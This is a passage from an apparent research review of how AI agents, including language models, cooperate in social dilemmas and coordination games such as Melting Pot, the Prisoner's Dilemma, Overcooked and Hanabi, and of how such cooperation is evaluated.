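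- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to win over their own villagers.
- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt.

The contest followed Melting Pot's protocol, including its resident and visitor modes. The background agents included naive altruists, stubborn agents and conditional cooperators. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the evaluation used 14 held-out ones with different settings and partners. Most background agents offered a chance to cooperate, but some in the evaluation did not, to test whether the submissions could adapt. The overall rankings combine results with both kinds of agent, so a high rank is not good evidence that a submission can protect itself from exploitation.

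Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in a scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had fitted their code to those scenarios. Teams also struggled with agents that said one thing and did another, which could mislead a partner without any hostile intent.

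Before the contest, the organisers listed the abilities each game required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate each agent's abilities. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

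These estimates are hard to separate from the effects of the individual games. Persuasion was listed for every game except Haggling, coordination only for Pub Coordination, and convention following only for Reality Show. A low score in Reality Show could therefore reflect trouble with conventions or with anything else particular to that game.

The organisers based the final ranking on a tournament in which five leading submissions and the baseline played with one another. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and score players by their results against each other. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

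| Agent | Rating in the evaluation (26 agents) | Rating in the final (6 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 1564 | **1561** |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |
| megamind | **1588** | 1433 |

Megamind, the agent that led the evaluation, came last in the final, behind the baseline. Its last place is uncertain because three other ranking methods put it fourth. All four methods agree on the top three. Megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while the winner, cgcal, looked for common ground while still pursuing its own profit. Six agents are too few to show whether looking for common ground works better with capable strangers, but the reversal does show how much a ranking depends on the partners. The winner's place in the evaluation ranged from 2nd to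 13th, depending on how the organisers combined the results.

### Generous and extortionate partners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent treats a generous partner differently from an exploitative one, which the contest scores don't show. The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). Each game lasted 30 rounds, and the model had instructions to maximise its total score.

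The partners followed fixed rules that set how likely they were to cooperate after each outcome. The strongly extortionate partner defected in the first round and never cooperated after the model defected. After the model cooperated, this partner cooperated with probability 0.69 or 0.54, depending on its own last move. The strongly generous partner always cooperated after the model cooperated, and sometimes did so after the model defected. Each type also had a milder version, and every model played 50 games with each of the four partners.

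The table gives two measures. One is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The other is its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after cooperating with a partner that defected.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
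| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B with a reminder about the whole game | **+0.80** | +0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the same reminder | −0.10 | −0.18 |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, while instruction-tuned models mostly learn to follow requests. Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models comply passively and reasoning models pursue short-term gains. But models within a group can differ greatly. Olmo, for example, is a reasoning model that barely distinguished between its partners. All five models are also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

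Qwen's written reasoning shows how it could go wrong. It reasoned that if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. This is correct for a single round but ignores how the partner will respond in later ones. When reminded that the best choice for a single round may not produce the highest total, Qwen cooperated more steadily with generous partners, but its cooperation with extortionate ones still collapsed. The reminder hardly changed Llama's behaviour.

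A model that behaves very differently with different partners is reacting to them, but it doesn't necessarily earn more points by doing so. Based on the probabilities that Jung and colleagues give, cooperating with the strong extortioner in all 30 rounds earns a player about 55 points on average, while always defecting earns 30. With the strong generous partner, the totals are 90 and about 69. Cooperation therefore earns more with both partners. Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner lowers a player's score and only makes sense if the partner can learn from it or others are watching, and neither was true here.

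In single rounds with strangers, reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-reputation partners than with low-reputation ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. But when their choice was private, reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect record than against those with a slightly worse one. A good reputation may therefore make a partner more likely to be exploited when nobody else will see it.

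### Changing the game so that cooperation pays

Instead of making models more cooperative, designers can change the rules so that selfish agents also gain from cooperating. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of doing this in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game about trusting another player with an investment, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price and gain by undercutting the other. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points. The researchers added these mechanisms to the games:

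- With repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, they meet a new partner each round and see that partner's recent record.
- With mediation, they can let a mediator choose their move. Everyone knows its plan in advance, which might be to cooperate if all players delegate and to defect otherwise.
- With contracts, they can agree on payments that depend on what each player does.

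Under mediation and contracts, the models drafted the proposals themselves and voted on them.

All four mechanisms can in theory sustain cooperation among selfish players. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, T is 3, R is 2 and P is 1, so the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) is 1/2, well below the continuation probability of 0.8.

Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, for over 50,000 decisions in total. The table gives each model's average payoff over all match-ups, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last row comes from a simulated population in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

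| | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.111 | 0.624 | 0.375 | 0.863 | 0.557 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 0.085 | 0.627 | 0.284 | **0.868** | 1.055 |
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 0.133 | **0.650** | 0.200 | 0.853 | **1.138** |
| GPT-5.2 | **0.143** | 0.588 | 0.325 | 0.760 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o | −0.132 | 0.496 | 0.344 | 0.243 | 0.450 |
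| Qwen3-30B | 0.090 | 0.535 | **0.399** | 0.583 | 0.778 |
| Average | 0.072 | 0.587 | 0.321 | 0.695 | 0.801 |
| Average after selection | 0.021 | 0.992 | – | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games. Its payoff was negative, so it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, while the other models earned slightly more. Selection then removed it from the population.

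Contracts worked best on average, but they divided the gains unevenly. Both versions of Gemini earned more than 1, which is possible because contracts move points between players. Claude earned only 0.557, though its results varied widely between games. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

Cooperation was much lower when partners kept changing. When models could see a partner's record, they usually defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected. But they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Also showing them the records of the partner's earlier partners lowered average cooperation from 0.321 to 0.227.

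The near-perfect averages after selection are encouraging evidence of robustness to selfish partners, but weaker evidence of robustness to hostile ones. Every model in the study pursued points, so a contract could give it a reason to cooperate. An agent that gains when a negotiation fails, like the adversarial agent of Abdelnabi and colleagues, can refuse to sign.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

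The models in *CoopEval* defected when defecting benefited them, but in other experiments some models cooperated when nobody benefited. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool and then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left; otherwise, they lose everything with probability p.

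The fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player ends up with 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing the fair share is better for the group only when p is above one half. At p = 0.1, players in a group that reaches the target end up with 20 units each, compared with an average of 36 if nobody contributes. At p = 0, there is no disaster to prevent, so players lose whatever they contribute and gain nothing.

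Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about the fair share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero. Contributions at zero risk help no one, so concern for the other players can't explain them.

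The prompt explains part of this. The standard version called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split, but it never stated the player's goal. More neutral wording made little difference. Most models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own final payoff mattered. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Instructions may also help to explain why the models in *CoopEval* defected so readily, since they were told to maximise their own points.

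When asked separately, several models correctly identified which of two strategies would earn more, and changed their answer as the risk changed. But they kept contributing about the same amount whatever the risk, so their failure to adapt can't be due only to an inability to compare the payoffs.

Huynh and colleagues also paired each model with five scripted partners, in 1,000 games. A model should give nothing if its partners never contribute, because the pool can't reach 120 whatever it gives, or if they always give 4, because they reach the target without its help. None of the five models did so in either case, and two kept contributing even after the outcome was settled. For a model that gives 2 each round, the outcome is settled after six rounds in both cases. With partners who give nothing, the pool then holds 12, and could reach only 108 even if everyone gave the maximum from then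 on. With partners who always give 4, it already holds 132.

Small differences between models could also sharply reduce payoffs. When two models shared a group, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round often caused a group of exact fair-share players to fail. If p is 0.9 and the pool ends at 118 because one player kept its last 2 units, that player's expected payoff falls from 20 to 2.2, and everyone else's falls from 20 to 2. Groups that had contributed more than their fair share could absorb such a shortfall.

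### Why unconditional cooperation can be a weakness

Tests with copies of the same model can't distinguish an agent that adapts to its partners from one that always cooperates. At p = 0.9, six agents that give 2 in every round reach the target and keep 20 each, and so do six agents that start with 2 but stop once others give nothing. The two kinds of agent differ when grouped with five players who never contribute. The agent that always gives contributes 20 units and ends with 2 on average, while the one that adapts contributes only in the early rounds.

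As in other social dilemmas, a greedy partner can also exploit an agent that cooperates regardless of what its partner does. If the partner is hostile, such an agent keeps investing in a project that can't succeed. A developer who looked only at how often copies of each model cooperate with one another might choose the most exploitable model.

A model may keep cooperating with a bad partner because it hasn't recognised what the partner wants, or because it has recognised this but doesn't change its behaviour. Researchers could distinguish these causes by varying the partner's incentives in some games and what the model is told about them in others. If the model changes its behaviour only when the prompt reveals the partner's aim, it had failed to infer that aim from the partner's actions. If it keeps cooperating even then, better inference alone won't help. The correct answers that Huynh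 and colleagues collected suggest that some models recognise risk without changing their behaviour, though the same may not be true of how they respond to partners.

Steady cooperation isn't always a losing strategy, however. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents tend to copy models that earn more. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because agents that give less always earn more than others in their group (as long as p is below 1). Groups then succeeded less often. In larger populations that mixed at random, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share at moderate and high risk. Its agents still earned less than any free-riders in their own group, but they probably belonged to successful groups more often.

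## What reward scores fail to detect

An agent can earn a high average reward with test partners and still fail badly in rare situations. The average also doesn't show whether people like working with the agent or whether one teammate gained at another's expense.

### Testing for rare failures

Suppose agent A earns a reward of 195 in every episode. Agent B earns 200 in 99% of episodes but 0 in the rest, because it gets stuck whenever someone leaves a plate on the counter. B has the higher average, 198 to 195. If its developers test it for 100 episodes, they have a 37% chance of never seeing the failure. If 10,000 people then use it for one episode each, about 100 of them will see it get stuck.

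Knott, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) that average reward hides failures of robustness, and that even a study with people is usually too small to reveal them. Developers also can't know in advance which situations will arise, because people change their behaviour once they start using an agent. In early trials, behaviour varied so much between participants that only a huge sample would have given clear results.

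Their alternative comes from software engineering, where programmers write unit tests: unusual inputs, each with the output that the program should produce. In Overcooked, a test puts the agent in a particular situation and checks whether it does the right thing within a time limit. The tests cover ten kinds of situation in three groups:

- State tests check how the agent copes with unusual situations in which the right response hardly depends on the partner. If there is a finished soup on the counter, the agent should deliver it. If it is holding an object it can't use, it should put the object down.
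- Partner tests check responses that depend on what the partner is doing. If the partner blocks the onion dispenser, the agent should take an onion from a counter instead. If the agent is in the way of a partner carrying soup, it should move.
- Memory tests use a partner that stands still or acts at random. The agent should take over the partner's work, but it can recognise such a partner only by remembering what the partner has done so far.

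Knott and colleagues began by listing situations, then found more by watching trained agents and playing with them in unusual ways. They kept only situations in which a person could easily see the right response. They also made several versions of each, because moving an irrelevant object can change what a learned agent does.

They developed the tests in existing kitchens, then designed four new ones to check that the approach worked elsewhere. Bottleneck has a corridor that fits one cook at a time, and Room is a large open space. In Center Objects, the best route runs through the middle, where there is usually space for only one cook. In Center Pots, the cooks have to get around pots in the middle.

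Each agent attempted each test 50 times, and its score was its average success rate. For comparison, each agent also had a validation reward, which was its average reward with 20 simulated partners that were absent from training. Ten of these partners were models trained to imitate human play. The other ten were hand-built planners, which choose a task such as delivering a soup, work out how to do it, and imitate human limits such as slowness.

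No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. A planner on its most capable settings scored 86% on the state tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the memory tests, so the tests are not unreasonably hard. But this planner has almost no memory, so an agent can evidently pass most of the memory tests without remembering its partner's behaviour.

### When tests and reward disagree

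Knott and colleagues then used both measures to judge several changes to training. One was to start each episode from a situation from a recorded game between people.

| Change to training | Test scores | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Varied starts, with cloned partners | Mostly rose | About the same |
| Varied starts, with planners as partners | Mostly rose | Fell |
| One planner instead of one cloned partner | Rose on state tests only | About the same |
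| Mixed population instead of cloned partners only | About the same | Rose |
| Several cloned partners instead of one | Rose | Rose |
| Several planners instead of one | Same or lower | Same or lower |
| More planners in the population, up to 500 | Rose slowly | Rose slowly |

A developer who saw only the validation reward would conclude that varied starts were useless or harmful. The same developer would overrate the mixed population of half cloned models and half planners, which raised the reward without making the agent better at the tests, most likely because the validation partners were the same mix.

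The two measures agreed in the last three rows, which is unsurprising because a change that makes an agent more skilled overall should improve both. Knott and colleagues suspect that a population of planners was too varied for the agent to learn from easily. They call their conclusions about particular training methods preliminary.

Hand-written tests can find only the failures somebody thought of, so a perfect score wouldn't prove an agent is robust. Leaving out ambiguous situations also excludes much of what makes coordination difficult. If a partner's hands are empty, the agent could reasonably fetch either a dish or an onion, and the better choice depends on the partner's habits. Knott and colleagues suggest that future tests could accept any of several reasonable responses. The test score is also an average, so an agent that scores 60% might fail four of the ten situations every time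 or fail each of the ten 40% of the time. Researchers should therefore publish a result for each situation.

### Separate runs and separate implementations

Zero-shot coordination is meant for agents from different designers, so the ideal test would have several groups write their own versions of the same algorithm. Because this is too expensive, researchers usually train one version several times with different random seeds.

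Wolski and colleagues tested whether this substitute is fair. They varied details that the description of Other-Play leaves open, such as the type of neural network, its initial weights and the learning rate schedule. They made 22 implementations and trained each one eight times. The agents played Yokai, a recent benchmark that its developers propose as an alternative to Hanabi. Half of the implementations did too badly in self-play to be informative, so the comparison covers the other 11.

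Agents from different runs of the same implementation averaged 4.89 points together (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Separate implementations therefore caused little or no extra miscoordination, although the intervals are wide enough to allow a gap of about 0.3 points.

The result supports the usual practice, but it covers only one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm, a multi-agent version of PPO. The same team wrote all 22 implementations from a list of known options, whereas an outside group might misread the description or make a choice that nobody on the team considered. Half of the implementations were too weak to include, so the result applies only if the other designers have built a competent agent.

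### Do simulated partners predict results with people?

Tests with *ZSC-Eval*'s partners ranked five training methods much as tests with people did, but few studies make this comparison. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* tries to make simulated partners more like people by building them from 147,621 Hanabi games played on a public website. Models trained only to imitate these games fail when play departs from their training data, and teams of them scored 0 in 71% of three-player games. The researchers therefore trained the models further with reinforcement learning that penalized departures from human-like actions, which reduced the share of zero scores to 0.3%.

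The finished models still resembled human players. In two-player games, they predicted a person's next action correctly 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones. They also gave hints about as often as people did. The organisers keep the models on their own server and allow each registered entry 1,000 games, so that developers can't fit their agents to the test. The table gives some of the first two-player results.

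| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a model cloned from public games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the players' conventions in its prompt | 9.91 | 0 |
| Model cloned from public games | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-Belief Learning came first without using any human data. It trains an agent to rely only on what the cards and hints reveal, without conventions, then builds more advanced policies from there. The mean scores don't show how unevenly some other agents performed. Fictitious Co-Play and Other-Play have almost the same mean, but Other-Play scored at least 19 in half of its games, so it must have averaged less than 9 in the other half. DeepSeek-R1, an older language model that played only 100 games, scored 0 in at least half of them and must have averaged about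 20 in the rest.

The organisers have not yet checked these results in games with people. The website's players also share a well-known family of conventions, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would work well with people who haven't learned them.

In a separate Hanabi study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played four games with each of two agents, from a pool of eight, and rated them as teammates. Off-Belief Learning agents received some of the highest ratings. Other-Play and a related method, Any-Play, had the highest average scores with a mixed group of unrelated agents but received low ratings. Off-Belief Learning also scored well above Other-Play with the challenge's human-like models, so in this case scores with those models matched people's opinions better than scores with the mixed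 group did. However, the study compared scores with ratings and did not test whether simulated games predict the score an agent earns with people.

Even the score people achieved with an agent only weakly predicted how they rated it. Excluding an agent that played at random, the correlation was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The correlation between ratings and an agent's average score with unrelated agents was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Participants could also press a button when a move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43% concerned cards the agent should have known were unplayable. Visible mistakes may therefore matter more to people than the final score, though seven agents are too few to separate the effects of their many differences.

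In Overcooked, the agent that does best with simulated partners sometimes also does best with people. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens, and it came first whether it was tested in cross-play, with models cloned from human play, or with people. But Jha and colleagues' agents scored higher than E3T in cross-play and lower than E3T with people.

People may also do better than simulated partners because they adapt. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) reports that a Maximum Entropy Population agent did well with people in Coordination Ring because it always moved counterclockwise and people adjusted to this. It did worse with varied simulated partners, which were less able to adjust.

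Researchers can also compare simulated partners' behaviour with people's directly. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* uses Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and builds partners with human-like reaction delays and limited perception. In a pilot study, 20 people, the constrained agents and ordinary agents all played the game alone. On a combined measure of 22 features of play, the constrained agents were 4.12 from the people and the ordinary agents were 7.41 from them. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average. The constraints made the agents more human-like, but the agents still differed from people far more than the two halves of the human group differed from each other.

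### What people want besides a high score

People often prefer the agents that score higher. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), the proposed agent improved the score, and 48 of 66 participants ranked it first. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a study with 119 people, found that its agent outscored two alternatives and received higher ratings than one of them for trust and smooth teamwork.

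McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained an Overcooked agent with adjustable settings that encourage or discourage tasks such as delivering dishes. They had 116 people play with three versions of it. Participants could change the settings in one version, only see them in another, and neither see nor change them in the third. At equal scores, people rated the controllable agent 1.39 points more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings on a 21-level scale, about as much as one extra dish raised the rating (1.23 points). Seeing the settings without being able to change them made the agent seem more predictable but not significantly more enjoyable.

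In three of the five kitchens, participants also tended to choose settings that kept the agent to one task, although other settings would have earned as much or more. Someone who judged these teams only by dishes delivered would conclude that the participants had chosen badly.

### Measurements that expose four faults

Rare failures can be hard to see in a mean score, so researchers can also report the share of games that end in failure, the lowest scores, the results of unit tests, and separate results for each type of partner. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi agents outscored human experts on average when playing with a wide range of partners. Human experts did clearly better than the agents when the partners were also experts, though each group played only a few games.

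**Incompetent partners.** An agent may score low because no agent could do well with its partner. In the Lunar Lander experiments, one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters. Agents trained with the constrained partners averaged 203.4 with new partners of that kind and 266.6 with partners from three other training methods. Every agent tested scored lowest with the constrained partners, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that these agents cooperate better with unfamiliar kinds of partner. Reporting regret, or the score as a share of the best response's score, would show how much of the difference is due to the partners. If partners sabotage strangers, researchers also need to measure regret from points partway through a game, as in *ROTATE*.

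Reward scores can overstate an agent's robustness when the test partners resemble those in training. Evaluators can correct for this by adding test partners made by a method that wasn't used in training and reporting those results separately. In Lunar Lander, Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 280.1 with new partners made by their own method and 232.6 with the other three kinds of partner. Some of this drop comes from the difficulty of the constrained partners. Without them, the second average is about 258, and the drop is about 23 points. For agents trained with a population that learned together, excluding the constrained partners shrinks the drop from 35 points to about 10. Testing with unfamiliar partners that are about as difficult as the familiar ones therefore gives a fairer estimate of how much an agent depends on familiar partners.

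**Exploitation within the team.** A team's total score can hide unequal gains or unequal work. In Overcooked, a score of 100 doesn't show whether both cooks worked or one did everything. Researchers can detect this by reporting each player's own return and counting the tasks each completes. If a simulated partner has a hidden reward, as in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, researchers know that reward and can use it to calculate the partner's return. For example, if a cook who wants tomato soup gives in and makes onion soup, the team's score may rise, but the cook's own return falls.

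Researchers can't calculate a real person's hidden reward, so they have to ask the person. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, using data from 409 participants in three studies. Ratings can't replace a record of who did the work and who benefited, because people may not notice that a partner is taking advantage of them. Researchers can check whether the ego agent itself is easy to exploit by comparing how it behaves with generous partners and with extortionate ones, as *SODE* does.
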